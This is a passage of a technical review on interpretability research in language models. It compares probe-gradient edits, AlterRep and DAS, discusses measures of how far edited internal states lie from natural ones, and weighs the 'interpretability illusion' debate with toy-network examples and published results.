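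In both versions, "nonlinear" covers two differences between the gradient attacks and AlterRep. The gradient attacks use a nonlinear probe and follow its gradient, while AlterRep uses linear probes and moves the state by a fixed rule. Attacking a linear probe with FGSM would help show which difference matters.

Khorasani and colleagues obtained a less favorable result for gradient attacks. They edited the final layer of two models, using sentences from the same collection. In Llama 3 8B, AlterRep had a reliability of 0.774, compared with 0.469 for PGD and 0.424 for FGSM. In Pythia 70M, both attacks reached 0.61 and AlterRep reached 0.49. The ranking in the last layer evidently depends on the model, and AlterRep can outperform gradient attacks in models other than BERT.

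Reliability also depends on the task. Khorasani and colleagues ran the test on CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tasks, and FGSM's reliability in Llama ranged from 0.095 to 1.000. On the task with the lowest reliability, completeness was 0.98 but selectivity was 0.05, so an experimenter who checked only the target property would have considered the edit a success.

Some perfect selectivity scores are weak evidence that the edit left other properties unchanged. In CausalGym, the non-target property was the type of the most recent preposition. In one task on reflexive pronouns, all four methods that Khorasani and colleagues compared scored 1.000 in both models. This is probably because the sentences contained no prepositions and the validation probe had learned to predict the same label for every state. Selectivity also covers only the properties that the experimenter chose to test. An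 edit that leaves the number of "keys" intact may still have changed the expected tense or meaning of the verb.

### When a larger effect is a warning

Canby and colleagues also passed the edited final-layer states to BERT's output layer and measured how often BERT still gave the correct verb form the higher probability. Since the edits reverse the subject's grammatical number, a successful edit should make BERT prefer the wrong form. At most settings, AlterRep's edits did so almost every time.

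The gradient attacks could reduce accuracy as much as AlterRep did, but only at values of ε above those at which they were most reliable. There, completeness was almost perfect but selectivity was much lower. An experimenter who increases ε until the model's behavior changes most will therefore tend to choose an edit that also alters other properties, and cannot attribute the whole effect to the subject's number.

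General damage doesn't fully explain the result either. If an edit only destroyed the information about number, BERT would still pick the right form about half the time by chance, or about 70 percent of the time if it always picked the singular, since about 70 percent of the test sentences have singular subjects. For accuracy to fall far below 50 percent, the edit must push BERT toward the wrong form. But that push could come from the altered number of the other noun or from a change that acts on the verb directly.

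Canby and colleagues take the link between reliability and behavioral effect as a sign that their scores are useful. In the final layer, the link is weak evidence for this. They report that it comes largely from completeness, and a natural final-layer state with a plural subject nearly always leads to a plural verb. Any change to the state that makes BERT prefer the plural verb "open" is therefore likely to make the validation probe output "plural", whether or not BERT uses number as an intermediate step.

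*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), which introduced AlterRep, checked for unintended effects with two controls that do not need a validation probe. The experiment changed whether BERT's states represented a word as being inside a relative clause. This edit should alter the choice of verb only where the clause matters and the nearby nouns differ in number, so the first control used sentences where both nouns are plural or there is no relative clause. The second repeated the edit with ten random sets of directions. Both controls would also work for gradient attacks.

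### Whether a validation probe can judge an unnatural state

Validation probes are trained only on natural states, so their predictions on unnatural ones are extrapolations. In the February 2025 preprint, Canby and colleagues use this to explain the low scores of INLP and RLACE, which erase the target property. They argue that a state without the property corresponds to no sentence, so it resembles nothing in the probe's training data. Edits that set the property to a new value score higher, in their view, because a sentence with that value exists.

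A gradient attack may not reach a natural plural state even if one exists. In the two-dimensional example with the optimal probe (2, 20), the shortest edit led to (0.04, 0.40), which was 2.8 standard units from the plural mean. A validation probe trained on other sentences from the same distribution would have nearly the same weights, so it would give this state a 98 percent probability of being plural, the same as for the plural mean. Completeness would be 0.98 even though the state has hardly moved along the main axis of variation.

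The same lack of suitable training data could therefore lower the scores of erasure methods and raise those of gradient attacks. The separate training set protects against quirks of one probe, such as leftover random weights, but not against a sensitivity that every accurate probe learns from natural states.

One kind of edit also has a harder target than the other. The table assumes that a validation probe uses the standard logistic function to convert its score into a probability. For erasure, it also assumes a scale from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even split.

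| Validation probe's score | Probability of "plural" | Completeness of an edit toward plural | Completeness of an erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An erasure has to bring the score into a narrow range around 0, while an edit toward plural only has to make the score high enough. Canby and colleagues maintain that their framework favors neither type of edit, but this difference alone could account for much of the gap between AlterRep and INLP, which use the same classifiers. It also means that an edit toward plural can go too far without lowering its completeness. A state with a score of 50 gets the maximum completeness even if no natural plural state scores above 10.

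Canby and colleagues varied the type of validation probe. The methods ranked in nearly the same order with linear and nonlinear probes, although AlterRep's lead in BERT's later layers shrank with linear ones. The ranking therefore does not depend on the validation probes sharing the attacked probes' architecture. But both types of probe can give large weights to directions in which natural states barely vary, so their agreement does not show that the edited states are natural.

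A more demanding check would use validation probes that weight such directions differently. In the two-dimensional example, one could use the probe trained on states with added noise (standard deviation 1), which relies mainly on the first number. Measured by this probe's output, the edited state (0.04, 0.40) is only 6 percent of the way from the singular mean to the plural mean, so the probe classifies it as singular. When two probes usually give similar outputs on natural states but such different outputs on edited ones, the experimenter has reason to doubt the edits.

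A validation probe may predict the property correctly from features that the later layers don't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal states down into many separate features, to switch off groups of features one at a time. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output had larger and more coherent effects on behavior, while switching off features that mattered only to the probe mainly changed the probe's prediction. These were ablations rather than gradient edits, and most of the evidence comes from this one probe. Still, a gradient edit that changed only features that matter just to the probe could score well on completeness while barely changing the model's behavior.

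A method can also score well without targeting the property being tested. Khorasani and colleagues' method follows the gradient of the model's output and uses no probe or representation of number. Yet on the agreement sentences it had the highest reliability of the four methods in both models, 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia, with completeness of about 0.94 in each. The validation probe classified a push toward "are" as a change in the subject's number. In the final layer, completeness doesn't show whether an edit changed the property that leads the model to choose a word or only the choice itself.

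## Measuring how far an edited state lies from natural ones

Since validation probes can't show whether an edited state resembles natural ones, experimenters can collect natural states and measure how far the edited state lies from them. Several measures exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same state.

### Five measures of distance

Euclidean distance is the ordinary length of the difference between two vectors. Experimenters often divide the length of an edit by the length of the original state, ‖h' − h‖/‖h‖. A one-unit move counts the same in every direction, however much natural states vary in that direction.

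Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring distance in each direction in standard deviations of the natural states. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) passes a state if it lies within the distance from the center that contains 95 percent of natural states. But the measure depends only on the mean and covariance of the natural states, so an average of many natural states lies near the center and passes easily, although it may be unlike any of them. Khorasani and colleagues describe a similar problem at a model's input. If a model receives a weighted average of token embeddings instead of a single token's embedding, its text quickly loses fluency, even when its internal states are not edited.

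The distance to the nearest natural state can be measured without assuming anything about the shape of the natural region, but short edits barely change it. Changing each coordinate of a BERT state by 0.1 moves the state by 2.8. The variances that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured at layer 6 imply that two states of the same word in different contexts are typically about 12.5 apart for "winked" and 22.7 apart for "once". Moving one of two such "winked" states by 2.8, perpendicular to the line between them, would increase their distance only from 12.5 to 12.8, even if natural states never vary in that direction.

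Grant and colleagues also fit a local principal-component plane to the nearest neighbors of each natural state, keeping enough principal directions to cover at least 95 percent of the local variance. The residual is the edited state's distance from the closest plane. It measures movement in directions in which natural states hardly vary, but not movement within the plane, however far. It also depends on the number of neighbors used.

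Earth mover's distance compares sets of states. It is the smallest average distance the states in one set must move to turn it into the other. It can miss errors because it doesn't take into account which edited state belongs to which sentence. If the edited states for two sentences each landed exactly where the other should be, the distance would be zero.

The table gives four quantities for the earlier two-dimensional example, where plural states average (2, 0.2) and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. All edits start from the singular mean, (0, 0). The residual here is the edited state's distance from the line through the plural mean along the main axis of variation.

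| Edited state | Length of the edit | Euclidean distance from plural mean | Mahalanobis distance from plural mean | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.04, 0.40), the shortest probe edit | 0.40 | 1.97 | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| (2, 0.2), the plural mean | 2.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0.8), too far along the thin axis | 2.15 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| (8, 0.2), too far along the main axis | 8.00 | 6.00 | 6.0 | 0 |

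The last two states are equally unusual by Mahalanobis distance, but one has a tenth of the Euclidean distance of the other, which has no residual. The shortest edit is also far from the best one, so a small ‖h' − h‖ is no evidence that an edit reached a natural plural state.

Mahalanobis distance requires a covariance matrix, which is difficult to estimate in 768 dimensions, so *In-Distribution Steering* first reduces the states to their main principal components. This reduction can understate the distance for probe-gradient edits, which tend to move a state in the low-variance directions it discards. In the example, the shortest probe edit ends at a distance of 4.0 from the singular mean when both axes are used, but it would appear to be only 0.04 standard deviations away if the experimenter kept only the main axis.

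### What to compare a distance with

A distance means little without the same measurement for natural states. In a 768-dimensional space, natural states have a typical Mahalanobis distance of √768, or about 28, from their own mean, so an edited state at that distance is not unusually far from the mean. The earth mover's distance between two samples of natural states is also above zero, because the samples contain different sentences. Grant and colleagues therefore report this distance alongside the one between edited and natural states.

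The natural states should include some with the intended value, such as the state from the "boys" version of the sentence about the boy and the keys, because otherwise an edit that changes nothing gets a perfect score. Grant and colleagues pair each edited state with a natural state that the edit should approximate.

Comparing an edit with random edits of the same length helps show whether its direction matters, but the conclusion can depend on how the random directions are chosen. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a dispute over sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a state imperfectly from its features. Gurnee found that replacing a state with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than moving the state the same distance in a random direction. Compared with more realistic random edits, the reconstruction errors no longer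 seemed unusually harmful.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) proposed a baseline that moves a state along the difference between two unrelated natural states. Moving it toward another natural state would also remove part of the original, because that direction is the other state minus the original. For a probe-gradient edit, it makes sense to include both this control and a random direction. A random edit mostly leaves the natural region, so a probe-gradient edit that does no worse than a random one may still leave it too.

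### How common interventions leave the natural region

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius r, with one state at the right edge and another at the top. Copying the first state's horizontal coordinate into the second gives a point r to the right of the center and r above it. This point is outside the disc, at √2 (about 1.41) times the radius from the center.

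The proof shows that some swaps leave the disc, but most may stay inside. If the states are spread evenly over the disc and the experimenter pairs them at random, about 9 percent of the swaps end outside. Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes contain the result of every possible swap.

They then measured three interventions in language models:

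- **Mean-difference patching** adds the average difference between two groups of states. They applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct in 100 contexts, at four token positions and in every layer.
- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaces a state with its rebuilt version. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with natural states.
- **Boundless DAS** is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They compared 1,000 edited states from a 7-billion-parameter model with natural ones.

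In all three cases, the earth mover's distance between edited and natural states was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. This was true of mean-difference patching and DAS even though they usually changed the model's behavior as intended. Grant and colleagues caution that the larger distance doesn't make the methods invalid, since some departures from natural states are harmless.

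*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports how far sparse autoencoder reconstructions lie from the original states when no edit is made. The distance was 38 percent of the original states' length in Gemma 2 2B and 164 percent in GPT-2 small, yet the models' text remained about as coherent as before. A large Euclidean distance therefore doesn't always mean worse output.

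A successful intervention also doesn't imply a small distance. Grant and colleagues trained a small network to sort artificial states into ten classes using two features. Ordinary DAS produced the intended answer in 99.7 percent of tests, with an earth mover's distance of 0.032 between edited and natural states along these features. Training the swaps to land near natural states instead reduced the distance to 0.007, with nearly the same success rate of 99.9 percent.

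A probe-gradient edit can end farther from natural states than a swap can. In the disc example, a swap always ends within 1.41 radii of the center, but a gradient edit without a size limit can end arbitrarily far away.

### Activation basins

Whether a departure from natural states matters depends on what the later layers do with it. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested this in OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and two Llama models by rotating a natural state toward another direction while keeping its length constant. They passed each rotated version through several layers and measured how quickly the resulting state changed with the angle.

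Finlayson and colleagues found that the result changed slowly near a natural state. With a random direction, it changed fastest after a rotation of about 90 degrees. They call the slow region a basin because the layers bring nearby states closer together relative to those around them. When they rotated one natural state toward another, the rate of change usually peaked between two separate basins.

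They also constructed artificial states with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. Mahalanobis distance can't distinguish the two groups, but natural states generally grew longer as they passed through the model's layers, while artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer, this difference separated the groups with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997, depending on the model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation).

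After more layers, the artificial states began to grow like natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. However, a state that looks natural again may have moved into the basin of a different natural state instead of regaining its original meaning. Some of the experiments removed the preceding text to isolate the feedforward layers, so they did not measure any correction from attention to other words.

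Larger edits can move a state into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese by adding a vector at layer 16, the difference between the average states of Wikipedia articles in the two languages. They tested the vector at its original length, at a single tuned length, and at a length chosen separately for each state to place it at the bottom of the next basin. The table shows how often the model's most probable next token was Chinese in 10,000 tests on each kind of text.

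| Length of the edit | English Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One tuned length | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Separate length for each state | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible length for each state | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Aiming for the basin helped, which is evidence that basins affect the output. But most of the improvement came from tuning a single length, and the best possible length still did better, so the bottom of a basin isn't always the best target.

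The distance a state can move before the output changes also depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated states at an early layer of six language models and measured the effect near the end. The models resisted small rotations in all the directions they tested, but less so in directions associated with a concept, such as gender or wealth. For two such directions, they fitted the limit of this resistance with the equation

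|a/a₀|ᵖ + |b/b₀|ᵖ = 1

where a and b are the movements in the two directions, and a₀ and b₀ are the limits for moving in one direction alone. If p is 2, the model has no special sensitivity to these particular directions. Random directions gave a p of about 2, and concept directions about 2.3. If a₀ and b₀ are equal, a p of 2.3 means that an equal mixture has to move only about 5 percent further than a single concept direction. If the same rule held for 100 directions, an equal mixture of all of them would have to move about 35 percent further. An FGSM edit changes every coordinate by the same amount, so it may well be such a mixture, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test probe gradients.

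### How output quality declines

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) modeled what happens as edits become larger. They steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B by adding m times a fixed vector to a state, then computed the probabilities of two matching answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. The ratio of the probabilities measures the model's preference for the concept. Their sum measures utility, which is how likely the model is to give a suitable answer at all.

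Preference first changed in proportion to m and then leveled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain the decline by assuming that a state becomes less "valid" as it leaves the natural manifold. For positive m, their formula for validity is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)⁻ᵖ

where m₊ is the point of highest validity, and L and p (unrelated to the exponent above) control how quickly validity falls. Negative m has its own three constants. They model the log-odds of utility as βD(m) + b and those of preference as (αm + β)D(m) + b, with separate constants β and b for each.

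Suppose m₊ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, and the preference formula has α = 1 and β = b = 0. The change in preference is then m × D(m).

| Size of the edit, m | Validity, D(m) | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

An edit of 0.5 and an edit of 8 have the same effect on preference, although one leaves the state almost fully valid and the other almost entirely invalid. So the size of the intended effect can't show how much an edit has damaged the state.

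The formulas fit the measurements closely, explaining on average 94 to 99 percent of the variation in preference and 98 to 99 percent in utility, depending on the method. But the study did not measure distance from natural states, and each utility curve has eight adjustable constants, so other explanations of a smooth decline could fit as well. In some cases, utility rose slightly after a small edit. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unedited state may not lie exactly on the "utility manifold", so their manifold is a region of good output rather than the region where natural states lie.

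### Short and long gradient edits

If later layers correct small displacements, a short gradient edit can leave the output unchanged even when the model uses the property. At ε = 0.1, an FGSM edit of BERT's final layer has about 16 percent of the state's length and rotates the state by at most 9 degrees. In the models that Finlayson and colleagues tested, a random rotation of this size would usually stay well inside the basin. BERT may behave differently, and a probe's gradient is not a random direction. Still, an experimenter who edits an early layer should consider whether later layers absorbed the edit before concluding that the model ignores the property. The final-layer edits by Davies and colleagues avoid this problem.

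The opposite risk with a long edit is that it may change the output by damaging the state. To detect this, the experimenter can test edits of several lengths, apply random edits of the same lengths, and measure the model's general performance alongside the intended effect. If the intended effect appears while general performance remains intact and random edits do little, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

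### Evidence from probe-gradient edits

No published work appears to measure how far states edited with probe gradients lie from natural ones in current language models. The argument that these edited states often fall outside the natural region is based on the geometry of probe weights and on results for related interventions.

Bhalla and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They trained linear probes to detect ten topics, such as yoga and coffee, in the states of four language models. They then edited the states by adding a multiple of a probe's weights, which is equivalent to a single gradient step. All the probes classified their test examples perfectly, but changing the text required much larger edits with probes than with methods that translate states directly into words.

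In one example from Gemma 2 2B, an edit 0.7 times as long as the state produced a passable sentence about a yoga studio. At 1.1 times the state's length, another text repeated "the one and only" and never mentioned yoga. With the coffee probe, an edit 0.8 times the state's length produced a text about coffee, while one of 1.1 times produced a string of ones. These examples were selected, and they give the length of the edit rather than the edited state's distance from natural ones. Still, the useful edits were already most of the state's length, and somewhat longer ones ruined the text.

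*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports a similar drawback in a model that generates text by gradually removing noise. Edits along the gradient of the model's decoder could control a sentiment classifier's output, but text quality fell sharply as the constraints on the edits loosened.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* used true probe-gradient edits, with 100 steps and a nonlinear probe, though in small models of simulated worlds. One model predicts the next image of two moving discs. The paper scores an edit from −1, if the prediction matches the original scene, to +1, if it matches the intended one. Gradient edits scored 0.83 in standard Othello. With the discs, they scored −0.16, compared with −0.93 without an edit. The edits moved the prediction well away from the original scene but not all the way to the intended one. An experimenter who measured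 only whether the output changed would have counted this as an effect.

A linear edit in the same model made the probe output exactly the target value, yet the predicted image did not change. Later layers may have absorbed the edit, but the paper favors the explanation that the model predicts images without using the discs' positions in the form the probe reads.

The paper also trained a network to write a complete internal state from a description of the scene or board. The results suggest that average distance is an unreliable guide to whether an edit will work. In the disc model, the written states captured only 34 percent of the variance of natural states after the sixth layer, but edits there reduced the prediction error by two thirds. In Othello, they captured 88 percent after the last layer, but edits there tripled the error.

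## How an unnatural state can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason

Grant and colleagues contrast harmless departures from natural states, which have no effect on the later computation, with pernicious ones. A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behavior that appears only in other contexts. Their examples use average differences and swaps between inputs, but both definitions also cover probe-gradient edits.

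### Why harm depends on the claim

Suppose a later layer uses only the sum h₁ + h₂, and an edit raises h₁ by 3 and lowers h₂ by 3. The sum stays the same, but h₁ now contributes 3 more to it. The edit can therefore mislead someone measuring h₁'s contribution, though not someone studying what the layer does with the sum.

For this reason, Grant and colleagues argue that no fixed list of harmless departures can exist. Which departures matter depends on the claim. An experimenter may even want to make a change that should not affect the later layers, to check that it doesn't.

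In the sentence about the boy and the keys, a gradient edit might likewise make BERT switch from "opens" to "open" through a pathway that no ordinary sentence activates. The edit would still show that changing this state can change the verb, which may be enough for someone who wants to control the output. But it would be poor evidence that BERT normally uses the grammatical number of "boy" to choose the verb.

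### A hidden pathway in a small network

Grant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that receives a state of four numbers and computes three units from it:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the units' values and outputs "class A" if the total is positive. Each class has two natural states. The average class-A state minus the average class-B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds this difference to each class-B state to turn it into class A.

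| State | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

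Both edits produce the expected answer, with scores that natural class-A states also have. In case 1, however, the whole score comes from u₃, which is 0 for all four natural states, so the edit worked through a hidden pathway.

The edit in case 2 is harmless. The edited state's four numbers match no natural state, but the three units take exactly the values they have in class A, case 1, so anything computed from those units is also the same. Both edited states are 0.87 from the nearest natural state, so this distance doesn't distinguish the harmful edit from the harmless one.

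A probe-gradient edit can activate the same pathway. The linear probe with the widest margin between the two classes reads h₁ + h₂, which is 1 in class A and 0 in class B. Its gradient raises h₁ and h₂ by the same amount a, as FGSM would. Starting from class B, case 1, this gives

u₁ = u₂ = max(0, a − 0.5) and u₃ = max(0, 2a − 1)

At a = 0.5, the probe gives the same reading as it does for a natural class-A state, but the network's score is still 0. An experimenter who stops there would conclude that the network doesn't use the property. With a larger edit, the network outputs "class A", but half of the score comes from u₃.

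When the edit starts from class B, case 2, the same probe activates u₁ immediately, and u₃ stays at 0 until a exceeds 1. An edit of 0.5 therefore succeeds through u₁, which natural class-A states use. Whether a gradient edit activates a hidden pathway can depend on the input, so an average over many inputs can mix edits that work for the right reason with edits that don't.

### Checking the projection test

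Grant and colleagues test whether the unnatural part of an edit caused its effect. They move the edited state to the closest point in the convex hull of the natural class-A states, the set of all weighted averages of those states. In the example, the effect disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the departure from natural states caused the effect.

The closest point to both edited states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint between the two natural class-A states, and its score is 0. Every other point on the line between them has a positive score, so the test happens to use the only one that fails. Moving to this point also cancels the effect of the edit in case 2, which had worked through u₁ alone, so a lost effect can be a false alarm.

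The test counts averages of natural states as natural, but no input in this example produces the midpoint. The probe edit of 0.5 from class B, case 1 leads exactly to this midpoint. Its distance from the class-A average is therefore zero by any measure, yet the network doesn't treat it as class A. On a curved manifold, averages of natural states can also be states that no input produces.

Grant and colleagues also suggest checking which units an edit switches on. In this network, that check is correct in both cases, because u₃ is active only after the edit in case 1.

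### A change that appears only in other contexts

An edit can seem harmless in every test and still alter the model's behavior elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change. They extend their network with a third class, C, and a context value c that enters after the edit. The scores of the three classes are now

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

The network answers with the highest-scoring letter and breaks ties in favor of the earlier one. After the average-difference edit in case 1, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network therefore answers "A" when c is at most 0.75 and "C" when c is larger. An experimenter who tests only values of c up to 0.75 would see the edit succeed every time.

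Natural states don't switch to C until c exceeds 1.25, or 1.5 for class A, case 2, because C has to beat B's score of 0.25. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited state therefore produces an answer that none of the four natural states would. Grant and colleagues give 1 as the value below which natural states can't switch, because C's score is negative there, but this doesn't account for B's score.

The probe edit has a milder version of the same problem. With a = 0.6, it sets the units for class B, case 1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. From this state, the network answers "A" for small c but switches to "C" above 1.1, although both natural class-A states still give "A" at c = 1.2.

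In a language model, the other tokens' states can play the role of c. An edit at an early layer might produce the right verb in short test sentences and an unrelated word in longer ones. Ruling this out would require testing every possible context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. They recommend testing how sensitive the result is to context instead. Final-layer edits like those by Davies and colleagues avoid this risk.

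### Combining an ignored direction with a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a way for swaps between real inputs to activate a hidden pathway. They considered swaps along a single direction v of length 1:

h' = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Such a swap can change the output only if the two inputs differ along v and the later layers respond to movement along v. The problem arises when these two properties come from different parts of v. One part is causally disconnected: it differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other part is dormant: it could affect the output but hardly varies between natural states.

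Their toy network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The network ignores h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so swapping either one alone doesn't change the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. A swap along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, because the difference in h₁ has moved h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces.

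A probe-gradient edit can reach the same state without a source input. All four probes in the table decode x perfectly from every natural state. Each edit starts from (1, 0, 1) and follows the probe's gradient until the probe outputs 5.

| Weights of the probe | Edited state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (3.67, 2.67, 3.67) | 9 |

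The first probe leads to the natural state for an input of 5. The third gives the same output through the dormant number, h₂, and the fourth overshoots. Because h₂ never varies in natural states, a weight left over from a probe's random initialization can cause either error.

A swap can move the state only by using a difference between two real inputs, so it needs the ignored direction to move the state along a dormant one. A probe-gradient edit moves the state along a dormant direction directly if the probe gives that direction any weight, even if no two inputs differ there.

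### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model, GPT-2 small. They used sentences that mention two people, repeat one name as the giver of something, and stop before naming the recipient. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name.

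The feedforward part (MLP) of layer 8 lies between these heads but seems to contribute little. It computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into the 768 that it adds to the internal state. At least 2,304 dimensions of the larger space therefore have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one among the 3,072 numbers and one in the internal state after the layer. They then swapped values along each direction between sentences that differed only in this order. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A reduction of 100 percent means the average preference is gone, and a larger reduction means it has reversed.

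| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All 3,072 numbers in the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the internal state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that three key heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole internal state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

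In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the correct answer. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect. They therefore doubt that the MLP normally carries this signal. The direction in the internal state passed the same test, and they regard it as faithful to the model's computation.

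They also tested a direction calculated from the gradient of the later heads' attention scores. Swapping the internal state's value along this direction reduced the preference by 111.5 percent, or by 106.5 percent without the part of the direction that the heads ignore. A gradient can therefore find a sound direction, although this gradient came from the model's own computation rather than a probe's, and the swapped values came from a real input.

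In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, swapping activations along one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, or when they swapped the MLP's whole activation.

They connect this to ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by editing an MLP's weights. In layers 20 to 35, they closely approximated ROME's edits with changes along a single direction, and these changes also depended on an ignored part. This would explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Using a dormant pathway is fine for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but the edit's success doesn't show that the edited layer stores the fact.

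Makelov and colleagues expect the effect to be common, because it needs only an MLP between two communicating components. The MLP's activations will usually still distinguish the relevant inputs, and some direction among them will usually push the output toward the expected answer. They recommend working with the internal state instead, since every later layer reads from it. They found no direction in the state after layer 8 to which all later components are insensitive.

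Most probe-gradient experiments already edit the internal state, so they avoid this version of the problem. But dormant directions may still exist there, and that would be enough for a probe-gradient edit to produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural states will usually vary in some directions that the next computation ignores, so we should expect to find directions that mix ignored and effective parts. They consider this a fact about the network's geometry and no reason to dismiss an explanation.

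Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the toy network, h₃ carries the signal from input to output. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ seems to fail the test.

This result depends on leaving the remainder at its length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a swap along the subspace the remainder spans, which means scaling the remainder to length 1. The output then reaches 5 and h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues expected scaling to make the discrepancy larger. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes with scaling, and without scaling it reaches 2.6, more than h₃ does. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the faithful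 direction in the toy network, because only one direction there affects the output and every remainder therefore points the same way. In GPT-2's MLP, up to 768 dimensions affect the output, so the test is more informative.

They also object to the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of the predictions, which they consider a failure to find anything. They add that a reduction in preference can look large when little has changed. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a signal. The model's average preference for the correct name is about 33 to 1, and three components with an effect of this size would reverse it.

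Wu and colleagues object that, for the facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the other answer. This objection doesn't apply to the names, where the test used new names and sentence patterns. In the conference version of the paper, published under the same title, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, the lead developer of DAS, co-wrote both this version and the reply.

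Both sides accept the mathematics of the toy network. With rotated axes, the network computes x − x + x, and the disputed direction carries one of the two positive copies of x. We can therefore describe the network as having either one active pathway or three, two of which cancel. Wu and colleagues consider both descriptions legitimate.

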